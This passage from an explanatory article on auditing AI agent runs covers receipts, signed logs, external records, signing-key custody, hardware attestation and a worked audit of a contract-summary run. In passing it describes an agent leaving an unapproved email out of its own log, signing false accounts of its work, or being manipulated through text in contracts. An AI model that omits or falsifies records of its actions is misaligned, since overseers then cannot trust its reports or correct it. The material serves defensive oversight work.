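- the source document, the position of the passage, the quotation and its hash
- a digest of all the events, in order, up to the answer
- the version of the source and whether the agent had permission to read it

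Another digest covers all of these together. A verifier finds the claim in the answer, rereads the passage and recomputes the digests. If someone moves a receipt to another claim or run, at least one of these checks should fail.

The researchers started from valid receipts and made 1,280 substitutions, 128 of each of ten kinds. The verifier detected 1,275. The five misses were single cases in five different kinds. They also tested a simpler design, in which a citation and a trace share a run identifier:

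| Part swapped | Detected with citation, trace and run identifier | Detected with receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 22.7% | 99.2% |
| Evidence | 75.8% | 100% |
| Run | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| Source version | 71.1% | 100% |

The run identifier helps detect swapped runs but does little to detect swapped claims, because all the claims in a report have the same identifier. Removing any one part of the receipt lowered detection of the corresponding attack to between 1.6% and 6.3%.

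A valid receipt doesn't show that the source supports the claim. People labeled 384 pairs of claims and passages by whether the passage supported the claim. A rule that accepted every claim with a valid receipt accepted 94% of the unsupported claims. Requiring the claim and passage to share enough words lowered this to 32%. Also comparing numbers, names, dates and contradictory terms lowered it to 7%, but this stricter rule rejected about 15% of the supported claims.

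Anyone can compute the receipt's combined digest, because it isn't a signature. Someone who can replace the stored answer, trace and receipt together can therefore create a new set that passes. To prevent this, the harness has to sign the receipts. The method also assumes that the harness recorded the events correctly.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. The record can still be incomplete or false, and the artifact can still be wrong. Rampalli (2026) makes this point with the phrase "Tamper-Evidence Is Not Honesty" in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, a draft standard for agent records.

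Missing entries are the hardest problem. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March. Each needs an advance approval, recorded by a separate server, that names the recipient and the attachment. The audit can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable:

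- For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the approval server's complete log has no approval. This single email contradicts the claim about March.
- For another, the approval server's log was lost in a storage migration. Nobody can tell whether an approval existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable.
- The agent's log is signed and its hash chain is intact, but it lists three emails where the mail gateway's log lists four. The fourth is also undecidable, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

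Zhao proves that no audit can support such a claim from the agent's own log alone. If the agent sent an unapproved email in March and left it out of the log, the log would be the same as if it had sent only approved emails. An auditor who reads only the log can't tell the two cases apart. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed logs would be identical too.

An audit therefore needs a record that the agent and its harness don't write. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over the harness's log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. In the contract run, the file server's log could serve as the outside record. If it listed 210 opened contracts and the harness's record listed 240, the auditor would know that one of them is wrong.

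### Who should hold the key

The agent should never have access to the signing key, because it could then sign a false account of its own work, as could anyone who manipulated it through text in a contract. Kainan and Hershman place both the key and the log store outside every tool the agent can call. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to read any file its harness can read, so keeping the key out of the prompt isn't enough. It is safer to use a separate signing service, with its own account or machine, that accepts records only from the harness.

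This protects the record from the agent, but the company that runs the harness still controls both the key and the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log still requires trust in its operator if the operator also runs the storage system. A supplier in a dispute over late payments would have good reason to want someone outside the company to hold the hashes.

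### Hardware attestation

The signature also doesn't show what software the operator was running. Someone could replace the model or switch off a safety filter, and the harness would keep signing well-formed records. *Hardware attestation* addresses this with a security chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). As the machine starts, the chip accumulates hashes of the software that loads. An auditor sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it along with the hashes. The auditor then compares the hashes with those of an approved setup.

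*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) ties an agent's recorded outcome to the state of the machine by adding the outcome's digest to what the chip signs. In a small test, the verifier accepted a normal case, flagged a changed model digest, recognized an old signature as expired and rejected a forged outcome. Sokolov simulated the chip in software and used a made-up model digest, so the test shows only that the protocol can work.

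Real hardware would still have limits. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the operator has to include the model in the measurements, which many operators don't do. If the contract pipeline calls a model over the internet, a chip in the department's own server can't measure that model, so only the model's provider could supply the evidence. Even when the measurements confirm which model ran and on what machine, the model can still misread contract 117.

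### Why a rerun may give a different output

Rerunning an agent may not settle doubts about the record, though rerunning an ordinary program often does. SLSA describes *reproducible builds*, in which the same inputs always give an identical file, so several independent parties can build the file and compare digests.

Models usually select each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different text. To repeat an output, the department would have to save the sampling settings and the exact state of the random number generator. Sokolov notes that even this may not be enough, because processors that work in parallel can add numbers in a different order, and rounding makes the order matter. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference this small can change which of two almost equally likely words the model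 selects, and all the text that follows may then change.

A second attempt can therefore produce a different summary even if nobody forged the first, and a matching summary does not prove that the recorded run took place. An auditor learns more by rerunning the checks on the stored files, because programs such as `rows.py` give the same result each time.

### Secrets, redaction and retention

Traces contain whatever the agent saw, including passwords, prices and personal data. Deleting an entry from a signed log breaks the chain, so the department has to plan for deletion before the first run. Known secrets, such as passwords, should never enter the log. The harness can replace each one with a visible marker before it computes the hash.

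For other sensitive content, the log can hold only hashes and basic facts, with the content encrypted and stored elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that erases the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the log entries and records the erasure as a new entry. Auditors can still verify the chain and see what the system decided, but not the content behind it.

In the system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each entry has its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive just those three keys. The software derives these keys from a single key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key can read every entry. Deleting one entry's key does not erase the entry, because anyone with the batch key can generate the deleted key again.

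A hash can also reveal short or predictable content. If the log contains the hash of a payment term, anyone can hash every number from 0 to 365 and see which one matches. Rampalli recommends a *salt*, a random value that the harness adds before hashing. The harness should store the salt with the encrypted content and erase both together.

Removing content from a Git repository's history gives every later commit a new identifier, so signed statements about those commits no longer match anything in the repository. SLSA allows an organization to remove content from a repository's history only for legal or privacy reasons, under a documented process that should require two people.

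Legal minimums for keeping logs can be short. According to Kainan and Hershman's summary, the EU AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, subject to data-protection law. The duty begins in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The duty may not apply to a contract table, and six months would be too short anyway if the department uses the table to pay invoices for years. If the department has to delete a transcript earlier, the signed statement still shows that the transcript existed, but nobody can use the transcript to check the agent's work.

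### An audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor receives `summary.docx` a year after Monday's run.

1. **Hash the artifact.** The digest is f61a. If no statement has this digest, someone may have edited or converted the file, and the auditor needs the original before going further.
2. **Check the signature.** The auditor gets the public key from the internal audit office rather than from the folder that holds the statement, since a forger could have put a matching key there. The signature is valid, and the signer is the department's signing service.
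3. **Find the run.** The statement names run 7c41e09b and gives b7d3 as the digest of its record. The stored record matches, and the last hash in its log is the one that the harness sent to internal audit on the day of the run.
4. **Confirm the producing step.** The record shows that `write-summary` read the table a25c and wrote f61a. The lead agent ended the run with a final message, so the summary isn't a substitute written by the harness.
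5. **Test the inputs.** The auditor compares the contracts in the archive with the digests of those the subagents opened. Of the 240, 239 match. Someone has replaced contract 052 since the run, and the old version is gone. The file server's log confirms that the subagents opened all 240 files.
6. **Rerun the checks.** `rows.py` and `recount.py` pass again on the stored files, as they should, but neither compares the table with the contracts. If a person read 20 contracts chosen at random, the chance of including number 117 would be only 1 in 12. The auditor therefore has a model compare every row with its contract and a person confirm each flag. The model flags row 117, and the person finds the amendment on the last page. Two of the summary's counts are therefore wrong as well. The auditor also compares the work report with the transcripts, claim by claim.
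7. **List what could not be established.** As in Zhao's method, each open question comes with the evidence that would settle it:

| Open question | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Was row 052 right when the agent wrote it? | The version of contract 052 that the subagent opened |
| Did the provider run the model version named in the record? | An attestation from the provider's own hardware |
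| Did the agent do anything that the harness didn't log? | Network and file-server logs that cover every action the agent could take |
| Why did the subagent record 30 days after reading the amendment? | Possibly nothing, since the trace may not contain its full reasoning and a rerun may turn out differently |
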